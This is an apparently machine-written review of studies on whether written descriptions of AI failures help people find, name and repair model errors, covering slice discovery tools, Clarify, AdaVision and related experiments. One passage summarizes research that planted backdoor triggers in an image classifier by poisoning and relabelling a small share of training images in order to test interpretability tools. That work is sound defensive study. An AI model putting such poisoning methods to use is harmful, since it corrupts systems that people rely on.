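# Do written descriptions of AI failures help anyone fix or avoid them?

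## What a failure description is and what would count as help

A failure description is an ordinary-language statement of the kind of case in which an AI system fails, or of how or why it fails. Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and their errors tend to cluster. For example, a program may handle nearly every photograph well but fail on one type. Someone who notices such a pattern can describe it in words or pass on the raw examples, meaning the failing inputs, outputs or logs, without summarizing what they share. Developers, users, auditors and, increasingly, other AI systems write failure descriptions. Fewer studies than one might expect have tested whether these descriptions help anyone fix or avoid the failures.

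*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that wants to put a new object detector into a self-driving car, but the detector misses stop signs in snow.

### One failure, five reports

The company's test engineer could report that failure in at least five forms. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Form | In the stop-sign case | What the recipient still has to work out |
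|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | 200 photos in which the detector missed a sign | What the photos have in common |
| Score | "It finds 85% of stop signs" | Which signs it misses |
| Named group | "It misses stop signs in snow" | Why, and what to do about it |
| Causal account | "There were few snowy images in training" | Whether more snowy images would cure it |
| Instruction | "Do not rely on it in snow" | When it becomes safe to ignore the instruction |

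The named group and the causal account are failure descriptions in the strict sense, and the instruction has one folded into it.

A named group is the easiest of these to check. Suppose the detector finds 85% of all stop signs but only 55% of those in snow. The performance gap is accuracy on all the data minus accuracy on the described group, here 30 percentage points. A description is correct if the gap on new photos exceeds a threshold the tester chose. Johnson and colleagues used 20 points for their main results.

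The causal account is harder to verify, and it can be wrong even when the named group is right. Perhaps the training set held plenty of snowy photos, and the model fails because snow hides the edges of the sign, or because most of those photos came from one car with a dirty lens. The right repair depends on the cause, since adding more snowy photos won't fix a dirty lens, but the instruction is sound advice regardless.

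Researchers make this distinction in slightly different ways. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, distinguish the pattern of outputs a system tends to produce from the reason it produced a particular output. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), which deals with free-text reports from users, separates how an output is wrong from why the system went wrong. For a program that captions images, the researchers asked users how the caption was wrong (for example, it mentions a tennis ball when the dog has a frisbee). For a program that detects eyeglasses, where the error is easy to see, they asked why it might have happened.

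### Whether action needs words

A program that sorts a detector's errors into groups gives the engineer sets of photos. Johnson and colleagues argue that somebody has to describe a group in words before the company can act on it, for example by sending test cars to snowy regions for more data or holding back the new detector in places where it snows. They call this description "a prerequisite step", and add that acting on a false one can waste the effort or even make the detector worse on other groups.

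The rival view is that the examples, or a test built from them, can prompt the same action without a written description. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) briefly trained a classifier in the ordinary way, listed the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second classifier with those examples repeated many times. Nobody described what the hard examples had in common. They tested the method on four datasets with a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, rose by 16.2 points on average, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The gain closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training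 and a method that needs a group label on every training example.

Liu and colleagues still used named groups to tune their method, and found the group labels on their small validation set essential. Somebody must already have noticed that the background mattered in order to label it.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, chose new training data without naming any group of images. They turned each image into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar images similar lists. For each class, they fitted a straight boundary between the images their classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. An image's position relative to that boundary shows how closely it resembles the errors. In one test, they deliberately made one subtype in each class rare, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. Adding the images that most resembled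 the errors raised accuracy on the rare subtypes more than adding random images or the images on which the classifier was least confident. The method can also pick a caption for each pattern of errors, and the team used these captions to interpret the errors and to prompt an image generator for extra training pictures. They noted that a generator working directly from the numbers could make the pictures without a caption.

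The car company could likewise rank its unlabelled footage by resemblance to the misses, pay people to label the top few thousand frames, and retrain the detector. If snow is the problem, most of those frames would show snow, without anyone having to describe the problem. A test can also work without a description. If the detector must find 80% of the signs in a certain folder before launch, engineers can try fixes against that folder without knowing what its images have in common.

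Holding back the roll-out is harder without words. The ranking applies to photos, but a planner has to decide in which cities and months to launch. Once somebody has written "snow", the planner can check weather records. So the claim that words are a prerequisite looks too strong for data collection but fairly plausible for roll-out. Whether words are needed probably depends on how far removed the action is from the data where the failure appeared.

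### From a true sentence to a working repair

A failure description helps only if it is true, the reader understands it, the reader acts on it, and the action works. Researchers often test one of these conditions and assume the rest, which is risky because one condition can hold while the next fails.

Many studies don't even check whether their descriptions are true. *What could go wrong?* (2024), a paper on describing errors in computer vision, criticizes earlier methods for producing descriptions without evaluating them quantitatively.

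A description can also be true without helping its reader. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online in a game in which a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, each worth between minus 10 and 10 points. After each round, a teacher either typed messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same shapes and colours as the learner; others saw only the point values. With a shared view, typing and demonstrating worked about equally well, with average final scores of 100 and 98. Without it, learners who watched demonstrations averaged 105, but those who got messages averaged 59, the same as players with no teacher. Teachers who couldn't see the colours wrote things like "first one was -7", which may be true but gives the learner no rule for the next round. An engineer who warns drivers about "low-contrast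 signage" could likewise be giving them a true description they can't use.

Understanding a failure does not guarantee useful action either. In one of Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake learned that their AI aid was unreliable on certain kinds of review. They did no better on those reviews, probably because they still could not tell whether to overrule the aid.

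A sensible action may also fail. The company may buy its snowy photos, retrain, and find that the detector still misses the signs, or now misses them in rain. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who often fixed one problem and then saw the model start failing in unrelated ways.

A good result doesn't show that the description helped either, unless we know what would have happened without it. Suppose the company reads the description, buys 5,000 snowy photos and ends up with a better detector. Any 5,000 new photos might have had the same effect, or the engineers might have spotted the snow themselves after ten minutes with the folder of misses.

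### A fair comparison

To settle whether a written description helps, an experiment would take one failure and one kind of reader, and give some readers the description, some the raw examples, some both and some neither. Readers with neither show what people manage without help. Comparing readers who have both with those who have only examples shows whether the description adds anything, and comparing description alone with examples alone shows whether it can replace them. All readers need the same amount of time, because a sentence takes seconds to read and 200 photos take many minutes. Saving that time is a real benefit, but it is separate from a better repair. The experiment should measure the repair itself or the accidents avoided.

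Few studies run anything like this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a publications database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. Only 128, or 0.7%, mentioned human testing in the title or abstract and had done some. A keyword search will miss papers, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 did little more than ask participants whether the output seemed explainable.

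Research on robots comes closer. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), 41 people saw simulated robot failures with no explanation, an explanation the researchers had scripted, or one a model had generated. The researchers scored whether each person could identify the fault and its solution. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), Wang, Liang and colleagues showed 24 people a household robot failing to put a cup in a sink. The failures appeared as plain video, video with sensor readings, selected still frames, or still frames with commentary written by a language model. The researchers timed participants as they worked out when and why the robot failed. The version with commentary did best overall, but its main advantage over plain video was speed, and accuracy was similar. Adding sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate. The study did not test the commentary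 without the frames or have participants fix the robot.

Neither words nor examples are probably better for every lesson. In the game that Sumers and colleagues ran, demonstrations tended to teach a simple lesson (circles are good), but only learners who got messages from a teacher with a shared view gave full weight to the fact that one colour of circle was worth most. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), a study of artificial agents teaching one another, similarly found that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language worked better on hard ones.

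Readers' opinions are a poor measure of whether a description helps. Across three tasks, Cabrera and colleagues compared people working alone, people with an AI aid, and people with the aid plus descriptions of where it was weak. In two of the tasks, only the people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than those working alone. Yet they rated the aid no more trustworthy or helpful than people without descriptions did, so a survey would have missed the benefit. A description can also seem to fit its examples well and still be wrong. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many photos in a group fitted a description and whether the description was correct. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave a general warning in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

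### Human readers and machine readers

People need summaries partly because nobody can look through 50,000 photos and remember them. A sentence is short and draws on what the reader already knows about snow. The stop-sign detector takes only images, so a sentence can change it only after somebody uses the sentence to produce new photos or labels. A language model accepts both text and examples, so the fair comparison can be made with a language model as well as with people.

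Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) ran a large part of this experiment in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*. They gave seven language models eight solved maths problems, each with a wrong answer and a right one, and then had the models check or correct answers to new problems, or solve the problems themselves. One version included a written explanation of the mistake between the two answers, and the other had no explanation. Leaving the explanations out gave better results in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, though the margins were often small, averaging around two percentage points for correcting and solving. The result may not extend to other kinds of examples, because a right answer next to a wrong one lets a model work out the difference for itself, and a folder of missed stop signs would not. Each explanation also covered one mistake, whereas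 a failure description covers a pattern across many. No version gave the models explanations without the wrong answers.

Machines can also work from material that no person could read directly. A neural network produces its output by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks behave, often by working out what the activations represent. Much of the interest in this research comes from alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Unlike the stop-sign detector, which performs the intended task but does it badly in snow, a misaligned system may be highly capable and still pursue something its developers did not want. Tests that look only at the system's behavior may not reveal this.

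In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should judge their findings by what people can do with them. They distinguish an insight from an action, which they define as a decision that someone would not otherwise have made. They want researchers to carry out the action where they can, and to compare it with simple methods such as rewording the model's instructions or training it further. They also distinguish faithful explanations from understandable ones, because an explanation may match what the model computes and still be of no use to its reader. In their scheme, the useful form of explanation depends on the reader. A developer choosing training data wants an analysis of individual data points, an end user wants a rationale in everyday terms, and an auditor wants a summary of the whole system.

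Their definition of an action covers only human decisions. Read literally, it excludes a program that works from activations to correct a model without producing a sentence, even if the correction works. That exclusion seems wrong for anyone who cares more about getting a safe model than about understanding it.

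## Naming a failure from a group of errors

An engineer who has collected photos of stop signs that a model missed still has to work out what the photos have in common. Johnson and colleagues measured how often people get this step right. They showed 15 computer science students, all with some background in machine learning, groups of photos on which an image-recognition model had made many errors. The students wrote down where they thought the model fails, and the researchers checked the descriptions against a new sample of photos.

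The model recognised everyday objects in photos from COCO, a public image collection, and the researchers planted no faults in it. They picked five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each kind, they took four groups of photos from each of three sources, 60 groups in all. Two of the sources, Domino and PlaneSpot, are slice discovery algorithms, which sort a model's errors into groups, or slices, without a list of the features that matter. Both led the published benchmarks at the time. The third source was a baseline that picked at random from the model's misses.

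Each student worked through 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each slice came from. For each slice, the screen showed 20 photos, with a red border around each miss. The student wrote one description to fit as many of the 20 as possible, then marked the photos it fitted. Three students described each slice, so the study produced 180 descriptions.

### How the two algorithms group errors

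Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers (embeddings). A picture and a phrase that suit each other get similar lists. Domino then looks for clusters of photos that resemble one another and on which the tested model makes the same kind of mistake. For every photo and every candidate cluster, it computes the product

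P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(true label | cluster)^γ × P(model's answer | cluster)^γ

and adds these products up over the clusters. It adjusts the clusters until the totals are as high as possible across all the photos. The number γ controls how much the labels and answers count relative to visual resemblance. With γ at zero, Domino would sort the photos by appearance alone. It returns the clusters in which the model's answers differ most from the true labels.

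*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the tested model's own activations instead of CLIP. PlaneSpot compresses the activations for each photo to two numbers and adds a third, the model's confidence in the right answer. It then clusters the resulting points and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so large groups with many errors come first.

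It isn't obvious which starting point is better. CLIP may detect features that the failing model doesn't use, while the model's own activations reflect what it responds to. Plumb and colleagues compared the two algorithms on models in which they had planted faults by mislabelling certain training photos, such as all those with zebras. On COCO photos, PlaneSpot recovered 48% of the planted groups and Domino 38%.

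### Checking a description against other photos

To test a description, Johnson and colleagues measured how much worse the model performed on photos that fit the description than on all photos of the object. They used a gap of 0.2 as the threshold for calling a description correct. In their example, the model finds the object in 70% of all photos but in only 33% of those that fit the description. The gap is 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37, so the description is correct. If the model had found the object in 55% of the fitting photos, the gap would have been 0.15 and the description would have failed, even though the model would still have done somewhat worse on those photos.

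Finding the photos that fit a description is the hard part. The researchers had CLIP rank the photos by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They did this without knowing which source had produced the slice. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they could not find 15 matching photos, so they judged correctness on the other 136.

CLIP also tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photos, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". The researchers therefore compared each description's photos with a CLIP-picked sample of the same object. The choice of comparison can determine whether a description appears to identify a failure. If the model recognised broccoli in 60% of the photos that fit some description, that would be 28 points lower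 than in the CLIP-picked sample but 2 points higher than in all the broccoli photos.

### How many descriptions were correct

Fifty-one percent of the descriptions passed. The table breaks the results down by source. Its third column shows the range across three methods of retrieving and comparing photos, and its last column shows the average number of displayed photos that students marked as fitting.

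| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Range across three checking methods | Fitting photos, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53–89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41–67% | 12.8 |
| Random misses | 35% | 20–48% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it stayed significant for thresholds from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot's lead over random misses could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot just missed the usual cutoff (p = 0.06). The test treated every description as independent although three came from each slice, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The ranking of the three sources looks more trustworthy than any single percentage, because it held under all three checking methods while the percentages varied widely.

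Students who looked at 20 unsorted misses still found a real weakness about a third of the time, so a good description depends partly on the reader. PlaneSpot had recovered more of the planted groups than Domino, but it did no better with human readers and may have done worse. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so this was a disappointing result for their own algorithm.

### Why a tidy group can mislead

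Earlier researchers often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning whether somebody could find a description that fits most of its photos. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of fitting photos and the performance gap, with a rank correlation of 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

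The likely cause is a selection effect. Suppose a detector finds 850 of 1,000 stop signs, or 85%. Of the 200 signs in snow, it finds 170, also 85%, and misses 30. An algorithm that searches for errors that look alike may well put 20 of those misses in one slice. An engineer looks at the 20 photos and writes "it misses stop signs in snow". The description fits every photo in the slice, but the engineer hasn't seen the 170 signs in snow that the detector found, so the slice doesn't show that the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere.

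Johnson and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, but a case in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) fits it. One of the Domino slices from a strong image classifier had the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The caption is clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of other images that matched it.

Readers also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one where they all saw broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The standard for agreement was lenient, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

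Some of the disagreement may come from the slices. Plumb and colleagues found that the algorithms often merged several planted faults into one slice. In a pilot for the student study, people who could write freely gave answers such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study asked for a single group, so two students could have described different parts of the same mixed slice.

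The study does not show whether the descriptions themselves were useful. Nobody used one to retrain the model, collect photos or warn a user. Students in every condition wrote descriptions, including those shown random misses, so the study compared ways of choosing which errors to look at. Another condition, in which the same slices went straight to a retraining program without descriptions, would have shown whether the descriptions added anything to the photos. The students also had no special knowledge of the subject matter, whereas a radiologist looking at missed tumours might write better descriptions.

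### Names written by a program

If people disagree about a slice, a program could name it instead, and Domino also does this. It takes the average embedding of the photos in a slice, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks, from a list of several thousand phrases, the one whose embedding is closest to the result. Without the subtraction, every slice of broccoli photos would tend to be named "broccoli".

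Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the names on natural images, using models they knew were weak on a particular group. The right name, or a synonym, came first for 35% of groups that were rare in the training data, 41% of groups where the model had learned a misleading correlation, and 39% of groups where the training labels were unreliable. It was in the top ten for about half the groups (49% to 57%). An engineer could check ten candidates, but would need a way to tell which was right.

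Gao and colleagues got worse names when they tested stronger classifiers, which make fewer errors to cluster. They had to raise Domino's γ from 10 to 40 because the default setting gave slices with no errors in them. Even then, 61.6% of the names, such as "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal", made no sense or left out the object in question. Replacing Domino's phrase-matching with a newer captioning model reduced the share to 33.3%.

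The sensible names were not very informative either. Gao and colleagues collected new images to match each name and ran the stronger of their two classifiers on them. It failed on 7% to 9% of these images, compared with about 1% of generic photos of the same objects and 11% of the original test photos. The names therefore identified slightly harder images, but not a serious weakness. Phrases that people had found by searching interactively led to failures 28% of the time.

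Other naming programs have similar trouble. *Clarify* (2024) reports that one often returned a near-synonym of the class name, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on four datasets with known weak groups. For each group, it took the slice that matched best and measured what share of the slice's ten most typical photos belonged to the group. Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86, depending on the dataset and model. HiBug2, a newer tool, scored lower than Domino on three of the four datasets. The paper's own method, also called CB-SLICE, scored between 0.78 and 1.0.

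Unlike the other methods, CB-SLICE can name a slice from the model's own reasoning steps, because changing a predicted feature shows whether it affects the label. It works only on models that first predict a set of named features, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a label from those predictions. Somebody has to supply the features and train the model that way, which rules out most existing systems.

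The waterbird dataset shows why naming a failure from a group of errors may be worth the trouble. The usual description, that classifiers get landbirds over water wrong, identifies a weak group but misses part of the cause. Konforti and colleagues found that their model got about 80% of those birds right. In one slice of the failures, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time in that dataset.

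They also gave Domino's naming step a group of women's faces whose sex a model had misclassified, and it returned "man". Since the model had only two possible answers, this name restates the error. The evidence for better names is weaker than the evidence for better grouping, because the researchers compared names only through selected examples and no users tried to act on them.

### Letting people test a guess

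One student in the 2023 study asked to see other photos while writing, to check how good the description was. Gao and colleagues had already built a tool like this, called AdaVision. The user types a phrase, such as "stop sign", and the tool fetches matching images from a collection of five billion and runs the model on them. The user marks the failures, and the next search combines the phrase with those images. The user can reword the phrase as a pattern emerges.

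Forty people with graduate-level training looked for groups of failures in strong vision models. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched by phrase alone. The simpler version also lacked some other aids, such as suggested topics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. A smaller experiment isolated that effect by comparing search methods on 12 fixed phrases, with one of the researchers labelling the first 100 images that each method returned. Searches that combined the phrase with earlier failures found more new failures than searches that used the phrase alone. For finding further errors, at least, the earlier failures provided information that was missing from the phrase.

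Gao and colleagues also tried to fix the failures. They took 20 images for each of 30 phrases found with the tool, retrained the classifier on these 600 images, and tested it on new images matching the same phrases. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on the original benchmark did not fall. They also ran a control that many studies leave out, in which retraining on 600 generic photos of the same objects raised accuracy to 82.5%. So more than half of the gain came from having more photos of the objects, and choosing photos from the failing groups added about nine points.

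This is better evidence of a useful description than a student's correct guess, because someone fixed a classifier. But it doesn't show whether the fix depended on the words. People used phrases to find the training photos, but the classifier learned only from the photos. A program that ranked images by resemblance to past errors, like the one Jain and colleagues built, might have found equally good photos.

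### Identifying a trigger that no test photo contains

All of these methods need images on which the model fails, so they can't find a fault that no available image triggers. For example, a detector might ignore any stop sign with a certain sticker on it. If no test photo shows that sticker, the methods have no errors to group and name.

Casper, Li and colleagues studied this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, which made the model answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time when pasted into any photo. Four were visual styles, such as redrawing the whole photo in the texture of elephant skin, which always made the model answer "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the model answer "cicada" 31% of the time. The researchers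 planted the patches and styles by adding the trigger to about one training image in 3,000 and changing the image's label.

The researchers then applied nine interpretability tools, seven from earlier work and two new, that can work without any image containing the trigger. Most of the tools generate pictures that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, in the hope that something resembling the trigger will appear. The researchers recruited ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. Participants had to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

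With any single tool, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. The group that saw every tool's pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. In general, none of the tools worked for the style triggers. The researchers also tested 16 tools of another kind, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Most did not clearly beat a simple program that marks edges, even though their task was easier because the images they received already contained a patch trigger.

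The success rates probably overstate how well the tools work. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, and "fork" is much easier to pick from a list than to come up with from a set of strange, distorted pictures. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between it and the wrong answer, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. On the other hand, participants could not test their guesses on the model, whereas an engineer who suspected forks could have done so with a photograph of one.

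The two 2023 studies tested people on tools and image models that are now outdated, so their percentages are best treated as historical. Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the multiple-choice questions, and it did worse than people did. That result is especially dated because AI systems have become much better at interpreting images. Researchers still plant faults to check investigators' answers, but they now often plant them in language models and have AI agents investigate.

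## Retraining an image classifier from a short phrase

Gao and colleagues repaired their classifier with new photos, but *Clarify* describes a system of the same name that doesn't need new photos. A user types a few words about what the classifier gets wrong, and the software uses them to select which existing training images to emphasize in retraining.

### From "red" to a new classifier

Clarify explains the steps with a toy classifier that should tell squares from ovals but has learned to rely on colour instead. The user sees test images of one class, here squares, with those it classified correctly on the left and its errors on the right. The squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it" with "red".

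CLIP then compares the word with every test square. If e_I is its list of numbers for an image and e_T its list for the phrase, their similarity is

sim(I, T) = (e_I · e_T) / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖)

Squares with a similarity above some threshold τ count as red. The user sees the two groups and a score for how well the word separates errors from correct answers, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose "red" includes 90% of the misclassified squares and excludes 80% of the others. The average of the two is 85%, so the score is 2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.7.

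The piles help the user work out why a score is low. If red squares turn up in the wrong pile, CLIP is handling the word badly, and "crimson" or "red square" may work better. If the piles look right, colour probably isn't the problem, and the user can go back to the images and try something else.

For the repair, the software applies the same word and threshold to the training squares. This gives two subsets, D> (similar to "red") and D≤ (the rest). Retraining minimises

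max( L(f, D>), L(f, D≤) )

where L is the classifier's average loss on a subset, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Say there are 950 blue squares with an average loss of 0.1 and 50 red ones with an average loss of 2.0. Ordinary training works on the average over all 1,000 squares, which is only 0.195. The new formula gives 2.0, and the only way to bring that down is to do better on red squares. A classifier that relies on colour can't do well on both subsets, so it has to find something else to go by, such as shape. The software retrains only the last layer of the network.

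### A rule for labelling images

The word "red" serves only to divide the classifier's training images into groups. Group DRO, an earlier method, already trains on such groups by minimising the loss on whichever group is doing worst, but somebody has to mark the group of every training image (for a bird photo, whether the background is land or water). A phrase with a threshold can do this marking instead. The user only picks the feature, which CLIP can already recognise, so the human effort is the same for a thousand images as for a million.

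The approach is therefore likely to fail when CLIP can't recognise the feature, and the researchers warn that CLIP covers medical and scientific images poorly. The phrase can be rough, though, because it only has to sort images. "Forest" may sort the waterbird photos almost as well as "land background".

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, provide some evidence that the marking matters more than the words. Like Konforti and colleagues, they worked with classifiers that choose a label from a set of predicted features. Six people looked through the features and ticked the ones that should not count, such as "beach" for a bird. In one type of classifier, trained on the waterbird photos, deleting the ticked features cut worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra also tried using the ticked features to score every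 training image. They gave more weight to images that broke the misleading pattern and altered some of those that followed it. Retraining this way raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, though with a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions.

The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4% in a second type of classifier. People judged each feature there from sample image patches with no accompanying text, so the procedure needed a person to identify a feature but didn't require a phrase to do it.

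### What 26 non-experts achieved

The Clarify team recruited 26 people online, all native English speakers with some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. Each worked on two classifiers, one that sorted the waterbird photos and one that sorted celebrity faces from the CelebA collection into blond and not blond. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, and ordinary classifiers often miss blond men. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset.

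The table compares the results with ordinary training and with two methods that use group labels on individual images, Group DRO and DFR. DFR retrains the last layer on data with balanced groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
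| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

On CelebA, retraining with the phrases raised worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points and lowered average accuracy by about two. Some of that gain didn't come from the phrases, since giving blond and non-blond faces equal weight was enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. The phrases added perhaps 18 points beyond that, which is still a lot for under three minutes of work.

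The trade-off was much worse on Waterbirds. The typical participant's phrase raised accuracy on the worst group by 6 points but lowered average accuracy by 12, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered the average by 8. Few developers would accept the phrase's trade-off unless errors on the rare group were especially harmful. The benefit also depends on how good the original classifier is. When the researchers switched to a larger version of CLIP, ordinary training reached 79.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, and a phrase written by one of the researchers raised this only to 81.8%. On CelebA, a phrase still raised the larger model's worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 88.8%.

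### Choosing each person's best phrase

The participants' averages somewhat overstate what a real user would achieve. Most people typed several phrases. The researchers retrained a classifier on each one and reported each person's highest worst-group accuracy. A real user would have to choose a phrase by the score on the screen, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires the group labels that Clarify is supposed to make unnecessary.

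The two ways of choosing led to different phrases. Among the phrases with the best on-screen scores for CelebA, "men", which names the known failure, appears repeatedly. The phrases that led to the best classifiers include "buns", "glasses", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". Some of these may be due to luck, since picking the best of several attempts favors lucky ones. "Buns" may also have worked because the formula treats the two subsets alike, so a word that picks out blond women leaves the men in the other subset. In either case, a successful repair does not show that the phrase correctly described the failure.

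Both datasets also suit the method unusually well, since researchers use them because each contains a misleading pattern that a person can name in a word or two. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Beyond the known pattern in CelebA, participants did notice that the classifier kept missing "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair, though some of those errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as blond.

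### The same minutes spent on labels

The study had no comparison group that spent the 2.7 minutes labelling images instead. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully, and 10.2 minutes for 100 Japanese characters. At those rates, a person could label between 26 and 61 images in 2.7 minutes, which seems like too few to be useful.

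A small labelled sample may be enough. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a model on such a sample to predict the background of a bird photo, used its predictions as group labels for the whole training set, and then ran Group DRO. Like a written phrase, the predictor can be used to label many images, but it is learned from examples. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.9% with 58 labelled photos to train the predictor, six of them from the worst group, and about as many to check it. It was 87.1% with half as many labels, roughly 60 in total, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Labelling 60 photos would take a little under three minutes at the faster rate and about six at the slower one.

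On CelebA the comparison is reversed. Nam and colleagues' smallest sample had 993 faces, which would take at least 44 minutes to label, and the result was 86.7%. The typical Clarify participant got within about three points of that in a fraction of the time. Only eight of the 993 faces were blond men, so someone labeling a random sample spends nearly all the time on faces that don't matter, whereas a phrase can pick out the rare ones directly.

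These comparisons are rough, because Nam and colleagues retrained whole networks while the Clarify team retrained only the last layer. More importantly, a labeller needs to be told what to mark, whereas Clarify's participants had to find that out. Labelling could also be more efficient. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used software to choose errors that probably belonged together, then used an annotator's answers on whether they shared a pattern. For some groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, 2% to 10% of the available labels were enough to identify the group with competitive accuracy. The repair itself remains untested, but the result suggests that choosing labels well, rather than at random, could greatly reduce the number needed.

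The closest thing to an equal-time experiment used text rather than images. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for YouTube comments they didn't want to see. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of three methods: labelling comments, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to a language model. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments its creator had labelled beforehand.

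Descriptions scored 0.14 higher than labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unwanted comments caught with the share of removals that were right. Accuracy did not differ between methods. On average, people got 95% of the way to their best F1 within five minutes of starting to write, but then struggled to improve. A version of GPT-4 applied the descriptions, while the labels trained a simple statistical classifier, which is a much weaker model. Participants were also describing what they wanted, which isn't quite the same as describing where an existing model fails.

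Participants' remarks about the experience may be more informative than the scores. They found it easiest to label comments when they could recognize an unwanted one but couldn't define it, and easiest to write descriptions when they had a clear, general preference. When their descriptions stopped improving, many pasted example comments into them.

### Unplanned failures in ImageNet

To move beyond datasets with a known flaw, the Clarify researchers used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos in 1,000 classes. They described 31 failures, each in a short phrase. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car, and it had trouble with red mushrooms and weasels in snow. Retraining with these phrases raised average accuracy on the hard subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2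 points.

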